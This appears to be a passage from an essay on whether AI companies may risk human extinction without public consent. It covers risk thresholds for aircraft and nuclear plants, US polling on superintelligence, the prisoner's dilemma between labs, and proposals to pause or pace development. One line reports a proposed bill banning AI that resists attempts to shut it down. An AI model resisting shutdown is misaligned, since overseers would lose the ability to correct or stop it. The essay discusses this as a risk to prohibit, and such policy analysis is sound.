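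The difference in scale is also enormous. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and about 40,000 people die on their roads. A ten-mile trip therefore has a chance of about

40,000 × 10 ÷ 3,200,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 8 million

of ending in a death. A launch with a 10% risk of extinction would be 800,000 times as likely to kill, and would kill everyone instead of one or two people.

Decker could reply that each death is equally final for the person who dies, whether it happens on a road or in an AI catastrophe. But a society can learn from road deaths. Engineers added seat belts and airbags after seeing how people died, and a country that has accepted too much danger can correct that decision, whereas nobody could after extinction.

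Nobody could compensate the victims of human extinction. If a driver kills a man, an insurer can pay his widow and a court can send the driver to prison, and the threat of both makes other drivers more careful. A company that killed everyone would never face a lawsuit, so lawmakers can't rely on punishing it afterward. That is a strong reason to require permission before anyone takes such a risk, even though nobody needs permission for each drive to work.

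Decker's view of death also creates a problem for his argument. He writes that death doesn't matter at all to people once it has happened. But if missing out on future life is no loss, preventing death from old age isn't much of a benefit, and if it is a loss, extinction would inflict it on eight billion people at once.

He also believes that everyone alive today would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. If he is right, developers have little reason to avoid asking people whether they accept the risk.

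### People who cannot wait

Waiting also harms people without their consent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A woman with a fatal nerve disease might gladly accept a 10% risk of extinction for a good chance of treatment. If a majority made up of healthy people votes for a ten-year pause, she will probably die before it ends.

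One reply is that a company that holds back from developing AI doesn't give anybody a disease, and most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them. But a legal ban also stops other people from helping, as a regulator does when it keeps a promising drug off the market, so patients can reasonably ask their government to justify the delay.

Giving everyone a veto would not solve this. The woman could veto the pause and a healthy student could veto the launch, which would leave no permitted option. To avoid that, people have to treat either launching or waiting as the default. Waiting is the better default because voters can end a pause whenever they like, though that doesn't help someone who dies before they do. A fair pause would therefore include help for the people it harms, such as more spending on ordinary medical research and on narrower AI tools for curing particular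 diseases.

### Limits for aircraft and reactors

Other industries have had to decide how much danger people may impose on the public. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces modern risk analysis to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer whose work raised the question "How safe is safe enough?" In 1969 Starr estimated that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from dangers others impose on them.

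Regulators set strict limits on risks imposed on others. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the limits for American aircraft and British nuclear plants in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Stuart Russell proposes a limit for extinction in the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), reasoning that if the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million a year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be much lower.

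| Event | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|
| Failure that prevents an aircraft from flying and landing safely, US | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| Nuclear plant kills a member of the public, UK: upper limit | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| The same event: level that regulators broadly accept | 1 in a million a year |
| Human extinction, Russell's proposal | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion a year |

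Between the two British levels, operators have to keep reducing the risk until further safety measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

Evan Hubinger's estimate of an over 10% chance of extinction within ten years comes to about 1% a year. For any one person, that is 100 times the risk that British regulators refuse to tolerate from a nuclear plant, and this comparison doesn't count everyone else's deaths. The annual risk is a million times Russell's looser limit and ten million times his stricter one.

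Surgery is allowed to carry more risk than a nuclear reactor, and much of that difference reflects consent. Heart patients regularly accept a 1% risk of death, and their surgeons aren't considered reckless, because the patients have agreed to the operation. People who live near a reactor may have had no choice. A defender of launching a superhuman AI could argue for the surgeon's standard on the grounds that AI, unlike a power station, offers a possible cure for aging. But an AI company that wants that standard has to get the kind of permission a surgeon gets.

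Some people would allow far more than Russell. Häggström discusses the "Faust parameter", a name the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave to the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of continued AI development. Aaronson's own figure is 2%, because he hopes that AI will protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give his, but he considers today's risk far above it. He also warns against applying the figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a fresh 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be

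0.98³⁵ ≈ 49%.

The total risk would grow more slowly if the releases shared an underlying danger, for example if they all depended on one safety method that either works or doesn't.

Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing the world's eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But he doesn't treat the figure as decisive, because philosophers disagree about how to weigh tiny probabilities of huge losses.

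AI companies don't appear to have numerical limits like those in the table. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to say which risks they would consider intolerable. In practice, they mostly name abilities that would trigger extra precautions, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Koessler and her co-authors recommend first setting an acceptable probability of harm, then using it to decide which abilities should trigger precautions. A limit chosen in advance makes it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting whatever risk it later finds, but it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and her co-authors think regulators have the most legitimacy to set such limits, and NDTV quotes Russell asking governments to do so for each type of harm.

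No regulator could enforce Russell's limit today. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that nuclear engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail, estimate the probability of each step and combine them. An AI system that can attempt almost any task may fail in ways nobody has thought to list. The European Union's AI Act and a California law call for assessments of the largest risks but mostly leave the methods undefined. Until someone can show that a system's risk is below one in 100 million, a law with that limit would amount to a ban.

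### What Americans say when pollsters ask

The most detailed survey on superintelligence is *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the polling firm Bryson Gillette conducted for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Its 2,000 respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" that far exceeds the best people at virtually all mental tasks. They also read that proponents expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks, then chose among several ways to proceed.

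Other pollsters have since asked simpler questions. For *The AI Safety Majority*, the advocacy group AI Policy Institute asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with statements. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports a second Bryson Gillette survey, which defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, cover how fast AI in general is developing.

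| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How should developers proceed with superhuman AI? | Never build it, or only once they confirm it is safe and controllable: 64%. As normal business or as fast as possible: 16% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | Should companies hold off on smarter-than-human AI until they can show it can be controlled? | Yes: 82% |
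| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered US voters | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | Opposed: 58% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | US adults | What should US companies do about powerful AI? | Stop until someone can evaluate its safety: 30%. Slow down: 47% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | US adults | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast: 64%. About right: 27%. Too slow: 8% |

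The results depend on the wording. The 82% is probably too high, because people tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, and few would say that companies should build something they can't control. Opposition is lower when the question doesn't mention a safety condition. The polls suggest that most Americans refuse consent for now but might give it later. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it. In the 2025 survey, however, 30% said nobody should ever build superhuman AI, so proof of safety might not change their minds.

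Campaigners sometimes overstate public opposition. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The institute announced that 5% support unregulated development. But in the full survey, 16% were content for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business or as quickly as possible, and others were undecided.

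None of these questions asked people whether they would accept, say, a 10% chance that everyone dies in exchange for a 90% chance of several more centuries of healthy life. In the 2025 survey, 66% called possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, and 58% called an end to disease, aging and death a good reason to build it, so many must have agreed with both. The polls therefore confirm neither Decker's belief that people would accept such a bargain nor Häggström's guess that they would find it absurd.

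The people surveyed are also all American. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, and Häggström's majority would have to come mostly from Asia and Africa. People in poorer countries might accept more risk, as Jones suggests, or less if they expect the benefits to go elsewhere.

Americans do agree that AI companies shouldn't decide alone. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. The 2025 respondents preferred international scientific organizations and government regulators, and ranked AI companies fourth. But *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports little agreement among voters about who should regulate the technology. Two-thirds of the 2025 respondents expected developers to build superhuman AI eventually, but that doesn't mean they consent to it.

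### "Someone else will build it"

Developers often answer that refusing would change nothing because a rival would go ahead. Amodei argues that if careful companies held back, they would deprive people of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian governments. In Fortune (2026), Russell says he believes every head of a major AI company "wants to disarm" but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its leader.

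Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the problem after a standard puzzle in game theory. In an invented example, companies A and B can each race or pause. The risk of extinction is 2% if both pause, 6% if one races and 10% if both race. Each company loses one point for every percentage point of risk. If only one races, it also gains 5 points by winning customers, and its rival loses 5.

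| | Risk of extinction | Company A's score | Company B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 2% | −2 | −2 |
| Only A races | 6% | 5 − 6 = −1 | −5 − 6 = −11 |
| Only B races | 6% | −5 − 6 = −11 | 5 − 6 = −1 |
| Both race | 10% | −10 | −10 |

A scores one point more by racing than by pausing, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and score −10, although they would have scored −2 if both had paused. The public has no stake in who wins the customers, but it faces five times the risk it would if both paused.

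This explains why a company races, but Häggström insists that an explanation isn't automatically an excuse. A burglar can't defend himself by saying that the door was open and someone else would have robbed the house. The argument is stronger if the company's involvement makes the outcome safer. Amodei hopes his company will do this by encouraging rivals to compete on safety. But the argument still depends on whether the rivals would have built the same thing anyway, and on whether joining them speeds everyone up.

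The industry's history gives some reason for doubt. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of all. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each group thought it important that the right people build superintelligence first, and the result was four competing companies instead of one.

The rival may also be a country. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump opposes a slowdown because China could gain an advantage. Häggström replies that Chinese leaders are unlikely to want to destroy the world any more than American leaders do. That is plausible, though leaders who don't want a catastrophe can still underestimate the risk or distrust each other's promises.

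At most, the excuse justifies a company's refusal to stop alone. It gives the company no reason to oppose a rule that would also stop its rivals. In the example, a law that made both companies pause would improve each company's score by 8 points. A developer who sincerely regrets the race should therefore support enforceable limits, including ones that would end the company's lead.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the danger worse, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning that competition. He doesn't think the industry should police itself, because even an honest leader has trouble judging a competition fairly while taking part in it.

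### Calls to stop or slow down

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 comes closest to Häggström's demand. It asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The Center for AI Safety counted over 50,000 signatories. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, but not Altman or Amodei.

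The statement requires public buy-in, a form of collective consent, as well as safety, so even a machine that scientists trusted would have to wait if the public didn't want it. But the statement doesn't specify which public has to agree, how large a majority it would take or who would count the votes. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that no developer had been asking humanity "if this is OK" and added, "We did", though the institute had asked only 2,000 Americans.

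Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed something similar for the United States in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, their bill would ban AI that surpasses human thinking and resists attempts to shut it down. It would also halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules. In a Data for Progress poll of over 1,300 likely voters, more than two-thirds supported the plan. If Congress passed the bill, Americans would have refused consent to the risk through their representatives, and a later Congress could reverse that decision.

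In their July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", the employees ask for much less. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they want the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, including Amodei's, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon passed 1,200.

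The letter therefore provides no consent and doesn't specify who should give it, but it does address the tools needed to enforce a refusal, which consent depends on. A referendum against superintelligence would achieve little if no government could tell who was building it or make them stop. However, the same tools could also let a few governments set the pace without asking anyone.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September and followed it with proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. He also wants government to be able to block risky training, and developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He rejects describing AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" because he thinks developers and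 governments can change the odds.

Amodei is right that the risk depends on what people do, but that doesn't settle whether anyone may take it without permission. A skilled taxi driver is more likely to clear the gap than a clumsy one, but both should ask their passengers before they try. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

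If Congress adopted Amodei's proposals, American voters would have an indirect say, as they do over nuclear plants. Officials could refuse a dangerous training run, but somebody would still have to decide how much risk is too much. Anthropic chose its own measures, which involve no outside consent, and could drop them without asking anyone. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists them as a 14-day wait before a new model helps improve the next one, and a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. A law would be harder to repeal, but people outside the United States would have a say only if their own governments joined an agreement.
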